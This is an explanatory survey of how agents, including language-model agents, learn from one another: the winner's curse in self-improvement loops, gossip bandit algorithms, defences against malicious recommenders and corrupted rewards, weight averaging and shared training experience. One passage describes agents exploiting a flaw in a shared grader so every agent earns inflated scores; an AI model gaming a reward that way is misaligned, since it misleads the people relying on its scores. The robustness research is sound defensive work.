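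Copying succeeded even though agents learned no new behaviour from 53% of Observe moves in the first stage. It succeeded because agents normally used the best behaviour they knew, so observers saw behaviours that others had already filtered. Innovate returned a random behaviour, most likely a poor one. When the researchers removed the filtering in further simulations, copying did badly. Similarly, a coding agent benefits from copying a setting that another agent has kept after trying several, provided that the other agent judged its trials correctly.

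The winner also gave old information less weight. It estimated a behaviour's payoff as a weighted average of the payoff it remembered and the average payoff of all behaviours, and the weight on the memory fell as it aged. For example, if a behaviour's payoff was 10 when an agent saw it 20 rounds ago, the average payoff is 2, and payoffs have a 5% chance of changing each round, the memory gets a weight of 0.95^20 ≈ 36% and the estimate is 0.36 × 10 + 0.64 × 2 ≈ 4.9. Successful entries also learned mostly when payoffs had just dropped, and otherwise kept using behaviours they already knew.

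The entries that ranked highest in the tournament tended to produce the lowest average earnings when a single entry filled the whole population. Copiers benefited from discoveries that other entries had given up earnings to make. Without those other entries, copiers depended on copying mistakes to introduce new behaviours and keep their earnings high. Rogers reached a similar conclusion with far less varied strategies.

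*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) describes a later tournament with 51 entries. It added a fourth move, Refine, which Rendell's tournament had lacked. Refine raised a known behaviour's payoff by smaller and smaller steps, and other agents could then copy the improved version. All agents benefited when the behaviours around them had been refined, but refining generally put the agent that did it at a disadvantage, because it gave up immediate payoffs while others got the improvement by copying. The four best entries did refine, but only under restricted conditions. Once behaviours were highly refined, an agent that copied once and never learned again could outcompete more sophisticated ones. The variety of behaviours collapsed at the same time, leaving fewer alternatives in use if the environment changed.

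### Why the highest score is usually too high

In the 2010 tournament, larger errors in observed payoffs hardly changed the ranking of the entries. Copy-the-best is more sensitive to error, because the highest score in a long list is usually due partly to luck. Schlag (1999), in *Which One Should I Imitate?*, found that an agent observing a sample of others should copy the most successful one most often, but must sometimes copy the second most successful.

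Suppose agents try 333 settings for the image program and none makes any difference. Every setting has a true score of 1.0, but other activity on the machines makes the measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the 333 is on average about 2.9 standard deviations too high, at 1.145. Agents that copy the highest-scoring setting would all adopt it for a speedup of nearly 15% that doesn't exist. The error grows with the number of settings tried, from about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 settings to 3.2 for 1,000.

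Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average overstatement when the candidates may really differ:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, κ is the number of standard deviations by which the best of that many candidates is expected to exceed the mean (2.9 for 333 candidates), and h² is the fraction of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. If the candidates are equally good, h² is zero and the whole lead is luck. If half of the variation is real, half of the lead is real on average.

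Accepting only apparent improvements has a similar effect even with one candidate. If a change makes a program worse and the measurement noise is as large as the harm, the change looks like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measurement overstates the change's effect by 1.53 times the harm on average, so the apparent gain is about half the size of the actual harm.

*Regimes* (2026) describes an automatic improvement loop that had this problem. In one run, the system started with a score of 0.88, which left little room to improve, and accepted five changes in a row. The first three raised its score by 0.09, but the last two were effectively coin tosses, and it finished only 0.01 above where it started. The paper proposes stopping when the gains from successive changes no longer exceed the noise.

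*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compared two methods of searching for reward formulas to train other programs, and retesting reversed their ranking. Each candidate's initial score came from three random starting points, or seeds, per training task. The best candidate from CMA-ES, which generates new candidates near earlier successes, scored 0.707, and the best from random search scored 0.610. On ten new seeds per task, all three CMA-ES finalists dropped, by 0.096 to 0.179, and the best of them scored 0.596. All three random-search finalists rose, and the best of them scored 0.632. The winner's curse, in which candidates picked for high scores tend to have been lucky, can explain the drops but not the rises, so the new seeds may also have differed in difficulty.

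### Re-running a result before adopting it

A fresh run of the winning setting corrects the error because nobody selected that run for its score. In the image example, it would give 1.0 on average instead of 1.145. The agent should judge by the fresh result alone, because averaging the two scores would keep half of the excess and make the setting seem 7% faster than it is.

Re-running the winner adds one run to the 333 that produced it, and re-running the top ten adds only 3%. But a single run has a standard deviation of 0.05, so it can't reliably separate a setting that is 3% faster from one that makes no difference. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. If the group is limited to 333 runs, it can test only 83 candidates four times each. The top average would then overstate that setting's true performance by about 1.2 standard deviations of a single run instead of 2.9, but the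 group would never try the other 250 settings, one of which might be a real improvement.

Peers can share the work of re-running a setting, but not through a leaderboard that keeps only the highest score, because every re-run is another chance for a lucky result. If 1,000 agents each re-ran a useless setting and posted their scores, the highest would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the setting's true average. Agents can avoid this if each one records the number of its re-runs and their total score in its own row, so that any agent can calculate the overall average.

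Agents can also re-run only the doubtful cases. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes teams of agents that run long series of experiments. Their system compares each gain with the standard deviation of repeated runs of the same code. It immediately accepts a gain of more than two standard deviations, re-runs a smaller gain with a second seed, and rejects any candidate that shows no improvement. This avoids many re-runs but doesn't account for the number of candidates. If 333 candidates were all exactly as good as the current best, and the current best's score were accurate, about eight would pass the two-standard-deviation threshold by luck on their first run. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the expected number is less than one.

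The re-run also has to repeat the step that introduced the luck. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained the same model repeatedly with the same data and settings, changing only the seed. The results varied between training runs about twice as much as the usual error bar suggests, since that error bar covers only the choice of test questions. An agent that copies a training recipe therefore can't check it by testing the finished model again. It has to train a new one, which may take hours or days but is still far less work than the 333 training runs needed to find the recipe.

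## What can be proved when agents recommend options to one another

When an agent re-runs a setting to check it, it uses up a run that it could have used on the best setting it knows. The standard mathematical model of this trade-off is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. An agent faces a fixed list of options with unknown average rewards. In each round it picks one option and sees only that option's reward. Its regret is the reward it loses by not choosing the best option every time.

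Suppose 20 agents compress images and can choose among 100 settings. A run scores 1 if it finishes on time and 0 if it doesn't. With batches of 64, 95% of runs finish on time, and with every other setting 85% do. Each run with another setting therefore adds 0.1 to an agent's regret on average. If an agent settles on a wrong setting for good, its regret grows in proportion to the number of runs, which theorists call linear regret.

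A good learner makes mistakes ever more rarely. One widely used method, the upper confidence bound rule or UCB, gives each option an index and picks the option with the highest one:

index = average reward so far + √(α ln(t)/n).

Here t is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried the option, and α sets how much the agent explores. With α = 4, the bonus after 10,000 rounds is 0.61 for an option with 100 tries and 0.19 for one with 1,000. The agent therefore retries options it has rarely tried, while the index of a well-tested option depends mostly on its average.

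Agents stop regularly choosing an option that is worse than the best by Δ once its bonus falls below about Δ/2, which takes about 4α ln(T)/Δ² tries in T rounds. Each try adds Δ to the regret, so the option adds at most about 4α ln(T)/Δ in total. For Δ = 0.1 and α = 4, this limit is 160 ln(T), and doubling the number of rounds raises it by only about 111.

An agent that works alone has to test each of the 99 worse settings enough to rule it out. If all 20 agents announced every result to one another, they could learn like a single agent and split the testing, so each would do the work for about five settings. But each agent would have to send 19 messages after every run. *Social Learning in Multi Agent Multi Armed Bandits* (Sankararaman, Ganesh and Shakkottai, 2019) showed that agents can do nearly as well by occasionally sending a random peer the name of one option. Each agent starts with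 a few options, adds every one it hears about, and never drops any. The proof covers only networks in which any agent can contact any other, and it requires agents to know in advance a minimum for the gap between the two best options.

### The Gossiping Insert-Eliminate algorithm

Chawla, Sankararaman and colleagues (2020) removed both restrictions in *The Gossiping Insert-Eliminate Algorithm for Multi-Agent Bandits*, using an algorithm in which agents drop options as well as add them. The algorithm divides the 100 settings into 20 groups of five. Each agent permanently keeps one group, called its sticky set, and also holds two temporary settings, so it tests 7 settings at a time instead of 100.

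The agents work in phases that grow longer. During a phase, an agent applies UCB to its seven settings. At the end, it asks a random peer which setting that peer used most in the phase. If that setting is not on the agent's list, the agent adds it and drops whichever of its two temporary settings it used less. The messages contain no scores. Asking for the most-used setting also gives some protection against the winner's curse, because UCB keeps testing a setting that was merely lucky until its average falls.

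An agent can still discard the best option by mistake. Suppose the best setting is a batch size of 64, which belongs to A's sticky set, and B receives it from A. After some unlucky runs, B might use it less than its other temporary setting and drop it. A can't drop it, and as the phases lengthen, A collects enough runs to recognise it as the best. From then on, A recommends it to every agent that asks. B will eventually ask A again, or ask another agent that got the setting from A. B's mistakes also become rarer, since each phase gives it more evidence than the last. Chawla and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, every agent eventually has the best option and recommends nothing else from then on.

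After that, an agent's list stops changing, and it pays only for the worse options that remain on it. The bound on an agent's expected regret after T rounds is

4α ln(T) × (1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃ + … + 1/Δ₇) + a constant,

where Δ₂ is the gap between the best option and the second best, Δ₃ the gap to the third best, and so on. The sum has six terms because seven settings include at most six worse ones, and it assumes that these are the six hardest to tell from the best. With equal gaps, six terms replace the 99 that an agent would face alone, so the growing part of the bound is 16.5 times smaller.

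Chawla and colleagues also proved that no reasonable algorithm can reduce long-run regret by more than a factor proportional to the number of agents, even if every agent sees every result. *Asymptotic Optimality for Decentralised Bandits* (2021) describes a later version in which each list eventually shrinks to the sticky set and the best option. In the long run, this version's total regret matches the lower limit for agents with unlimited communication.

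The guarantee holds only if a chain of contacts leads from every agent to every other, α exceeds 3, and the number of contacts grows faster than the logarithm of time. The last condition still allows very little communication. If contacts grow with the cube root of time, each agent asks for 100 recommendations in a million rounds. In simulations, communicating agents did much better than isolated ones even when contacts grew only with the logarithm, which would mean about 20 in a million rounds.

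Some agent must also have the best option in its sticky set. Dividing the settings among the agents requires each agent to know its own number from 1 to 20, so somebody has to number them before they start. If each agent instead drew five settings at random, there would be a 36% chance that nobody drew batches of 64. The agents could then lose that setting for good, which would make their regret linear. Drawing 15 settings each would reduce that chance to 4% but make each agent's list longer.

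The constant in the bound can be very large. For a gap of 0.1, α = 4 and contacts that grow with the cube root of time, the part that covers the wait until agents can recognise the best option comes to tens of millions. An agent that always chose wrongly would need hundreds of millions of runs to lose that much. The proof shows how regret grows in the long run, but not that agents benefit within a practical time. The evidence for that comes from simulations of groups of 25 agents with 75 options and a gap of 0.1 between the best two, where agents that exchanged recommendations had clearly lower regret than agents that worked alone.

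### What the network changes

The shape of the network affects only the constant term in the regret, the part that doesn't grow over time. An agent may lose something in every round until it receives the best option, so a slow network adds to its regret. Once every agent has that option, recommendations have no further effect, and the growing part of the regret depends only on which options each agent still tests.

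Suppose A recognised batches of 64 from the start and the number of contacts grew with the cube root of time, so that contacts fell in rounds 1, 8, 27 and so on. If every agent can contact every other, the formula for pull gossip gives about 6 contacts for the setting to reach all 20 agents, and the sixth contact comes in round 216. On a ring, the farthest agent is ten steps away and each step takes about two contacts, as with push, so the setting needs about 20 contacts, the last in round 8,000. Infrequent communication magnifies the difference between networks because the gaps between contacts keep growing.

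When agents contact one another in rounds 1, 2^β, 3^β and so on, the part of the bound that depends on the network grows like (log N)^β if all N agents can contact one another and like (N log N)^β if they form a ring. The general formula uses conductance, which measures how well the most isolated part of a network is linked to the rest. For 20 agents, conductance is 0.53 when everyone can contact everyone and 0.1 on a ring.

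In a star network, where 19 agents can contact only a central one, all 19 requests arrive at once, which is a practical problem. Chawla and colleagues give a version with random phase lengths that spreads the requests out, and the part of its regret that grows over time is the same.

### Malicious recommendations

These results assume that agents truthfully report the setting they used most. Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved that one malicious agent can cancel the long-run benefit of collaboration, however many honest agents there are. Their term "malicious" also covers faulty machines and spam.

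The malicious agent only has to recommend settings at random. If it joins the 20 honest agents, each of them contacts it about once in every 20 requests and hears any particular bad setting from it about once in 2,000. These recommendations never stop. While an agent isn't using a setting, the setting's UCB bonus slowly rises, so the agent tests it again whenever it returns to the list. Over time, the agent loses reward on all 99 worse settings, as if it had no peers. This can take a long time. If contacts come in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the 2,000th comes in round 4 million.

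Vial and colleagues' remedy is to block agents that give bad advice. If a peer's recommendation doesn't become the agent's most-used option in the next phase, the agent stops contacting that peer for a while. In their experiments, a block that starts in phase j lasts until phase j², so a peer blocked in phase 10 can make recommendations again after phase 100, and one blocked in phase 100 can do so after phase 10,000. The length depends on when the bad recommendation came, not on how many came before it. Honest agents make most of their mistakes early, when they have little evidence, so their blocks are short. A malicious agent can keep making bad recommendations, but its chances to do so become extremely rare.

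When all agents can contact one another, this rule limits the growing part of regret to the order of m + K/n, where m is the number of malicious agents, K the number of options and n the number of honest agents. With the theorem's constants, adding three malicious agents to the 20 honest ones raises long-run regret from the equivalent of 6 worse settings to 21, compared with 99 for an agent alone. The honest agents need not be a majority to benefit. With 1,000 options, ten honest agents among 100 malicious ones would have regret equivalent to about 407 worse options, compared with 999 for an agent alone.

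The bound holds whatever the malicious agents do, even if they collude, watch every honest agent's results, or give good advice for a long time and then abuse the trust. The harm they can do is limited because an honest agent judges each recommendation by its own rewards. A bad recommendation wastes some of the agent's runs but doesn't change the rewards it measures. In simulations with 25 honest agents, 10 malicious ones and 100 options, blocking cut regret by more than half.

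### When honest agents block one another

Blocking can also stop good advice. The 2020 proof assumes that every agent can contact the agent whose sticky set contains the best option. In most networks, the option has to pass through other agents, any of which may be on a neighbour's blocklist.

Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2022), in *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs*, constructed a case in which this goes very badly. Honest agents stand in a line, and one malicious agent can talk to all of them. The best option starts in the left half, while the agents in the right half start with only worthless options. The malicious agent recommends a mediocre option to one of the agents in the right half shortly before that agent's left-hand neighbour recommends a worthless one. The agent prefers the mediocre option, so the neighbour's recommendation doesn't become its favourite and it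 blocks the neighbour. But the neighbour is honest, and the best option can reach the agent only through that neighbour.

When that block is about to end, the malicious agent repeats the trick one step further along the line, with a slightly better mediocre option. At other times it recommends options that its target already prefers, so nobody blocks it. In the construction, the first attack comes in phase 256, the next block lasts until phase 258² = 66,564, and the one after that lasts until about phase 4.4 billion. Six honest agents are enough to reach phase 4.4 billion, and every two additional agents roughly square that number. The delay therefore grows doubly exponentially with the number of agents. Without blocking, news crosses a line in a number of rounds roughly proportional to the line's length.

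This sequence of events is unlikely, and its probability falls as the line gets longer. But the delay grows so much faster than the probability falls that the average delay is also doubly exponential. Until the delay ends, the last agent has nearly linear regret and would have done better on its own.

Agents in the example block a neighbour just after they have changed their own favourite, when they know least about which options are good. Vial and colleagues' refined rule therefore lets an agent block a peer only if the recommended option has had too few runs by the end of the next phase and the agent's own favourite has stayed the same for a long time. With the values they suggest for the proof, an agent in phase 300 could block a peer only if its own favourite had not changed since phase 10.

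The second requirement protects honest neighbours because recommendations flow both ways. If B has had the same favourite for a long time, its honest neighbour C has almost certainly asked B for advice in that time and received that favourite. C won't later settle on something much worse, so when B next asks C, it gets an option nearly as good as its own favourite. UCB will run that option often enough that B does not block C. Honest agents eventually stop blocking one another, and the best option then spreads much as it would by ordinary gossip.

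Under the refined rule, the growing part of an agent's regret is of the order of d + K/n, where d is the number of malicious agents among its own neighbours. This holds in any network where links work both ways and the honest agents form a connected group. In the example, an agent with no malicious neighbours incurs growing regret from 6 worse settings, the same number as if the network had no malicious agents, and an agent with one such neighbour incurs it from 15. Malicious agents elsewhere can still delay the arrival of the best option, but the bound on that delay is now polynomial instead of doubly exponential.

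Vial and colleagues compared the rules in random networks of 25 honest and 10 malicious agents. When each possible link existed with probability one quarter and the malicious agents recommended whichever bad option their target had tested least, the old rule did worse than no communication. The refined rule did better than both no communication and communication without blocking at every density they tried. When every agent could contact every other, the old rule did slightly better than the refined one, because it punishes bad advice more harshly and the best option spreads quickly anyway. In these tests, the refined rule required a favourite to have lasted only about six phases by phase 300, a shorter time than in the proof, because the proof's values were too cautious in practice.

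### Do language-model agents fit the assumptions?

These proofs cover agents that choose options by UCB, but language models choose by reasoning about what they see and may not explore enough. Jha and colleagues gave groups of ten agents a bandit with 25 options and 100 rounds. Each agent could look at a peer's latest option and reward before choosing. A hand-written program that applied UCB both to the options and to the choice of whom to observe earned about 0.26 more per round than UCB without peers. Three language models with between 14 and 20 billion parameters showed no clear gain from peers when the groups used the same amount of computation. Total reward fell by 21% for one of them, GPT-OSS-20B.

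The models were good at choosing what to copy. In 93% of cases where GPT-OSS agents copied an option, it was better than the best one they had found themselves. But once they could see good options, they stopped trying others, so the group tested far fewer. Sticky sets prevent this. Jha and colleagues tried a looser remedy, which required agents to try a new option without looking at a peer on a random 15% of their turns. Groups whose agents could observe peers still did no better than groups of isolated agents that followed the same rule. Agents also sometimes used up their computation deciding whether to look at a peer. Those running Qwen3-14B chose an option in 81% of rounds when they could observe peers, compared with 98% when they couldn't. More capable models might manage both problems better.

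Sticky sets also depend on cooperation. Once every agent has batches of 64, an agent could reduce its own regret by dropping its five sticky settings and leaving the testing to the other 19 agents. The same incentive to rely on others' testing underlies Rogers' paradox. The proofs exclude this behavior by assuming that every honest agent follows the algorithm.

The fixed list of options is harder to reconcile with language-model agents, which can write new strategies at any time. Vial and colleagues note that the list can be whatever options the agents know at the start, and the agents then find the best of those. A strategy invented later is in no agent's sticky set, so if its inventor and a few early adopters drop it after some bad luck, nothing brings it back. The inventor could keep it permanently, and the argument that the best option returns should then apply to it too. However, if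 agents kept every strategy they wrote, their lists would grow without limit, and so would the amount of testing.

#### Different rewards for different agents

The basic algorithm also assumes that an option is equally good for everyone. But a batch size that suits an agent with plenty of memory may be useless to one with little. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Heterogeneous Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chawla, Vial and colleagues, 2023) studies agents of M types. Each type has its own best option, and the agents don't know who shares their type. The paper compares this to reading restaurant reviews that praise a pizzeria without saying which style of pizza the reviewer ate.

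A slightly modified Gossiping Insert-Eliminate algorithm still works when at least one agent of each type has that type's best option in its sticky set. With M types, K options and N agents, the growing part of regret is then of the order of MK/N + M. For two types, 100 options and 20 agents, that is 12, compared with 100 for an agent alone. An agent could instead treat all agents of other types as malicious and use blocking, but the second term would then grow with the number of agents. For two types, 100 options and 100 agents, blocking would raise the total from 4 to 52. Without blocking, the second term stays small because agents of other types recommend only a short list of options, one per type. Those options are wrong for the listener, but bad advice adds little more regret once it has tested them.

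Recent work often has a different goal, which is for all agents to adopt the option with the highest average reward across the group. This suits a company that wants one setting for all its machines, but an individual agent may do worse. *Distributed Multi-Agent Bandits Over Erdős-Rényi Random Networks* (2025) covers the case where rewards differ between agents and the links between them appear at random.

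Peng (2026), in *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits*, adds rewards that change over time. If batches of 64 become slower for one agent and faster by the same amount for another, the best common setting stays the same, so agents that restart their learning after each change waste effort. In Peng's method, all agents periodically test the options equally often, share the results by gossip and switch only if the new results show that another option is best for the group. No method can avoid losing some reward when the best common option changes, because agents have to gather enough evidence to identify the new one and this information has to spread through the network. If the information takes ten rounds to spread and 20 agents each lose 0.1 per round, the delay alone causes a total loss of 20.

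The best common option can also change even if no agent's rewards change. Suppose two agents each gain 0.1 by using option X instead of Y, while a third loses 0.3. Y is better for the group, but X becomes better if the third agent leaves. Xu (2026), in *Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems*, analyses groups that agents join and leave, and mentions teams of language-model agents as one example. Newcomers bring estimates of how well each option will work for them, much as a language model brings what it learned in training. Errors in those estimates add to the group's regret, so frequent arrivals of badly informed agents can keep the group from settling on an option. If the same option stays best by a clear margin, new arrivals stop adding to regret once the group's uncertainty is small enough. Xu assumes that every agent can communicate with every other, so the analysis omits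 the network delays that Peng includes.

#### Wrong rewards

An agent that receives only the name of an option must judge it from its own rewards. Methods that pool data make fuller use of the group's experience but also let bad measurements spread. In *Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits* (2026), for example, agents repeatedly average their figures with their neighbours', and each message holds one number per option. Hu, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits*, point out that even a small amount of deliberately corrupted data can cause linear regret in earlier gossip methods of this sort.

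The DeMABAR algorithm discards extreme reports before averaging. Suppose an agent has ten reports on an option, including its own, and wants to tolerate two bad ones. It drops the two highest and the two lowest and averages the remaining six. This removes two bad reports that are far too high. Less extreme ones can remain, but honest reports above and below them limit the harm. The method works as long as fewer than half of an agent's neighbours are bad and the agent knows an upper limit on their share. Agents communicate only at the end of increasingly long periods, so the number of messages grows with the logarithm of time.

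DeMABAR also covers the case where rewards are corrupted for more agents than the group planned for. The bound then gains a term proportional to the total corruption, which stops growing if the corruption stops. But a flaw in a grader that all the agents share distorts rewards for as long as they use it. A strategy that exploits the flaw earns high scores for every agent that tests it, so the honest reports agree and there is no outlier to discard. The total corruption then grows with every run, and the bound allows linear regret.

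## What agents pass on: weights, experience, behaviour and text

In the bandit proofs, an agent can pass on a strategy by naming it, because the options are fixed and every agent can try them. Without a fixed list, the agent has to transmit the strategy itself. Suppose agent A has trained a small neural network to choose batch sizes. A can send agent B the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or a record of its runs for B to train on. B can also watch A work and imitate it, or read a description of A's method in words or code.

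### Weights

In gossip averaging, agents repeatedly average their weights with their neighbours'. Suppose A's network has a single weight of 0.2 and B's has 0.8. After they average, both have 0.5. If B then averages with D, which has 0.9, B and D both have 0.7. The three weights still add up to 1.9, so if the agents keep averaging in pairs, all three approach the overall average, 1.9/3 ≈ 0.63, without anyone having to collect the weights. However, the average doesn't depend on how good each weight is, so if B's 0.8 was the best value, the group has moved away from it.

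Gossip learning combines averaging with training. Ormándi, Hegedűs and Jelasity (*Gossip Learning with Linear Models on Fully Distributed Data*, 2011) designed it for networks in which each device holds one private record, such as a user's profile, so devices share models and keep their data. When a device receives a model, it averages it with the last one it received, adjusts the result to fit its own record and later sends it to a random peer. The models are linear, meaning they predict from a weighted sum of the inputs. Averaging two such models gives the same sum as averaging their predictions, so a merged model works like a weighted vote among all the models that went into it. The number of models merged into each one can double every round, but each message stays the size of a single model.

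Ormándi and colleagues proved that a model's excess error, averaged over its history, has an upper limit that shrinks roughly as ln(t)/t after t updates. In simulations, the models still learned when half of all messages were lost, the rest arrived up to ten rounds late and 10% of the devices were offline at any time. They learned more slowly under these conditions, mostly because of the delays.

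Averaging the weights of two working neural networks can produce one that fails, because the two may do the same job with their hidden units in a different order. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of x by adding max(0, x) and max(0, −x), so its input weights are 1 and −1. Swapping the units changes the input weights to −1 and 1 but leaves every output the same. Averaging these two networks gives input weights of 0 and 0, and the resulting network outputs 0 for every x. Agents can reduce this risk by starting from the same weights and averaging often enough that their networks stay similar.

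*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced population-based training, in which many networks train in parallel with different settings, such as learning rates. Every so often, a network that is doing badly replaces its weights and settings with those of one that is doing well. It then varies the copied settings at random, for instance by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, and resumes training from the point the stronger network had reached.

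A toy example from the paper shows why that matters. Two workers each start with two numbers, both 0.9, and have to reduce them to zero. One worker's training reduces only the first number, and the other's reduces only the second. Alone, each gets stuck at a score of about 0.4 out of a maximum of 1.2. If the weaker worker copies the stronger one's numbers every four steps and slightly varies its own direction of training, they reach the maximum. Most of the improvement comes from the copying, because each worker can continue from the other's progress.

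In larger experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues compared the method with random search using the same number of networks. On a set of 3D navigation and puzzle games with 40 networks, the method's best agent averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for random search. On four Atari games with 80 networks, the averages were 181% and 147%. Copying both weights and settings worked better than copying either alone. Populations of ten or fewer gave erratic and sometimes poor results because they settled on a fairly good strategy before finding a better one, a problem called premature convergence. Between 20 and 40 networks were enough to avoid this.

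Whether population-based training can run peer to peer depends on how each network chooses which other network to copy. In truncation selection, the bottom 20% of the population copy random members of the top 20%, which requires ranking the whole population by score. Two other rules need only one randomly chosen peer. In a binary tournament, a network copies the peer if the peer's score is higher. The other rule adds a statistical test on each network's last ten results, to avoid copying a peer that was merely lucky. Truncation selection did slightly better than the binary tournament when the networks generated images. But the machine-translation experiment used the statistical test and still improved on a heavily tuned baseline, from 22.30 to 22.65 on a standard measure of translation quality. Comparing networks in pairs therefore seems to sacrifice little performance, although picking the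 best one at the end still requires comparing them all.

#### Limiting a bad peer

A single faulty or malicious agent can move an average by any amount. Suppose five agents average their values with equal weight. Four have 0.5 and the fifth sends 100, so the average is (4 × 0.5 + 100)/5 = 20.4. To make the average 3, the fifth agent could send 13 instead.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (2022) proposes a limit on how far each neighbour can pull. (Researchers call agents that may behave arbitrarily "Byzantine".) The receiving agent calculates how far each neighbour's value is from its own, shortens any difference larger than a threshold τ, and only then averages:

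new value = own value + the sum of (neighbour's share × shortened difference).

With τ = 0.1 and a share of one fifth, the value of 100 moves an honest agent by only 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If τ is infinite, the rule becomes plain averaging, and if τ is zero, the agent ignores the other agents.

The threshold is hard to set. If it stays at 0.1, a malicious agent connected to all the honest ones can move them by 0.02 each round, which adds up to 1 after 50 rounds, so the threshold must shrink as the honest agents come to agree. But an agent can't tell how far apart the honest agents are without knowing which ones are honest, and *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) objects that this assumes the original problem is already solved. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024) covers both clipping and trimming, in which an agent discards the values farthest from its own, and proves an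 error bound that is twice as tight for a practical form of clipping.

### Experience

Agents that train by reinforcement learning try tasks, and training makes them more likely to repeat the attempts that earned rewards. They can share their attempts instead of their weights, so agents with different kinds of networks can learn from one another. In *Sharing is Caring*, Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025) tested this sharing with a method called SAPO on eight copies of Qwen2.5, a small language model with 0.5 billion parameters.

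The models trained for 2,000 rounds on arithmetic, logic and similar puzzles whose answers a program could check. Each model wrote eight answers to every question it received, then shared the question, the correct answer and its eight attempts as plain text. A receiver treated a peer's attempts as its own, no matter how unlikely it was to have written them. It scored them with its own checking program and updated its weights.

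Sharing helps because the training method compares each answer with the average of its group of eight. If two of the eight are right and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A peer's group with two right answers gives the model an example to learn from.

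Every model trained on eight groups of answers per round, and the researchers varied how many came from peers:

| Own groups | Peers' groups | Total reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 562 | – |
| 6 | 2 | 854 | +52% |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093 | +95% |
| 2 | 6 | 946 | +68% |

With six groups of answers from peers, performance swung up and down during training. Amico and colleagues suggest that good models were learning from worse models' answers, and that the shared pool got worse because all the models drew on it heavily and contributed little.

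The comparison is somewhat biased towards sharing, because models that shared could discard peers' groups in which every answer earned the same score, which are useless for training, while models that trained alone had to use all their own groups. Some of the improvement may therefore come from filtering. But sharing clearly passed on at least one skill. The team had planned to reward models for putting answers in the format the checker expected, but dropped the reward because the right format spread among the models almost immediately.

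The results were weaker outside the laboratory. In a public trial with thousands of volunteers' computers, Qwen2.5 models that shared their attempts did significantly better than isolated ones after about 175 rounds, but the slightly larger and stronger Qwen3 models did about equally well with or without sharing. The volunteers' models picked peers' attempts at random and didn't filter out useless ones, which may have hidden a benefit of sharing. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and in the controlled experiment every model could draw on all the others' answers, so the best mix might differ for larger models or sparser networks.

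A receiver that checks answers locally learns to avoid a peer's wrong answers, but checking doesn't protect it from a wrong answer key, because the key arrives with the question. If a peer sends a multiplication problem with a mistaken solution, the receiver will reward answers that repeat the mistake. Text that a model trains on can also carry traits that nobody reading it would notice.

### Behaviour

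An agent can also learn by watching another agent, even if that agent is not trying to teach it. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) studied this in a small grid world with three identical-looking goals. An agent earned 1 point for each goal it visited in the right order and lost 1.5 for each mistake. It could not see the order, but it could see two experts that were good at finding it.

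With ordinary reinforcement learning, every agent learned to visit one goal, collect a single point and stop, whether or not experts were present. An agent that earns nothing in an episode gets no training signal to change its behaviour, so it learns nothing from watching an expert succeed.

The researchers fixed this by also training the agents to predict what they would see next. An agent can't predict the scene without learning how the experts move, so watching them changed its network even when it received no reward. Most of the agents trained this way outscored the experts. They waited while an expert risked the penalties to find the right order, then followed it. When the researchers removed the penalty, the agents had little reason to copy and didn't learn to rely on the experts. This agrees with Rogers's argument that copying is useful because it spares the copier the burden of finding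 out for itself.

Agents that always trained beside experts became dependent on them. After about 500,000 episodes, one agent was getting worse at performing alone because it had stopped exploring when no expert was around. The researchers switched its training to 75% solo episodes and 25% with experts. It could still follow experts, and it did better alone than agents that had only trained alone. Imperfect experts also helped, though only one of five agents surpassed them.

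Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, wanted agents to remember a demonstration within the same episode, after the demonstrator had gone. They moved the game into a simulated 3D world with rough ground, obstacles and at least four goals. With five goals, an agent has a 1 in 12 chance of guessing a correct order. Their measure of transmission compares an agent's score alone with its score when an expert stays for the whole episode and when it leaves halfway:

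transmission = ½ × (score with expert throughout − score alone)/expert's score + ½ × (score with expert for half − score alone)/expert's score.

An agent that follows the expert perfectly but remembers nothing scores 0.75, because it matches the expert in the first case and earns half as much in the second. An agent that also remembers perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the expert scores 0.

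The researchers removed the training ingredients one at a time. Agents scored nothing if they lacked memory, an expert to watch, or an extra training goal of predicting the expert's position. If the expert never left during training, agents learned to follow it but not to remember the route. A fifth ingredient, making the worlds harder as the agents improved, was needed only in complex worlds. With all five, agents kept following the demonstrated route long after the expert had left, even when the expert was a human player.

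Each route earns the same points in either direction, so Bhoopchand and colleagues used the direction agents chose to show that they were copying. In all 1,000 trials, the agents completed the route in the direction they had been shown. When an expert demonstrated a wrong route, the agent copied that too, and kept following it after the expert left, even though it lost points. The agents had trained only with near-perfect experts, so they had no reason to learn which ones to distrust. Watching an expert does not reveal the reasons for its actions, and the team could not tell whether agents had memorised the path or the order of the goals.

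In one simpler version of the game, agents learned first to follow the expert, then to remember its route, and finally to find the order by experiment, without needing the expert. Agents trained without an expert never reached that last stage, so imitation helped the others reach it.

### Text and code

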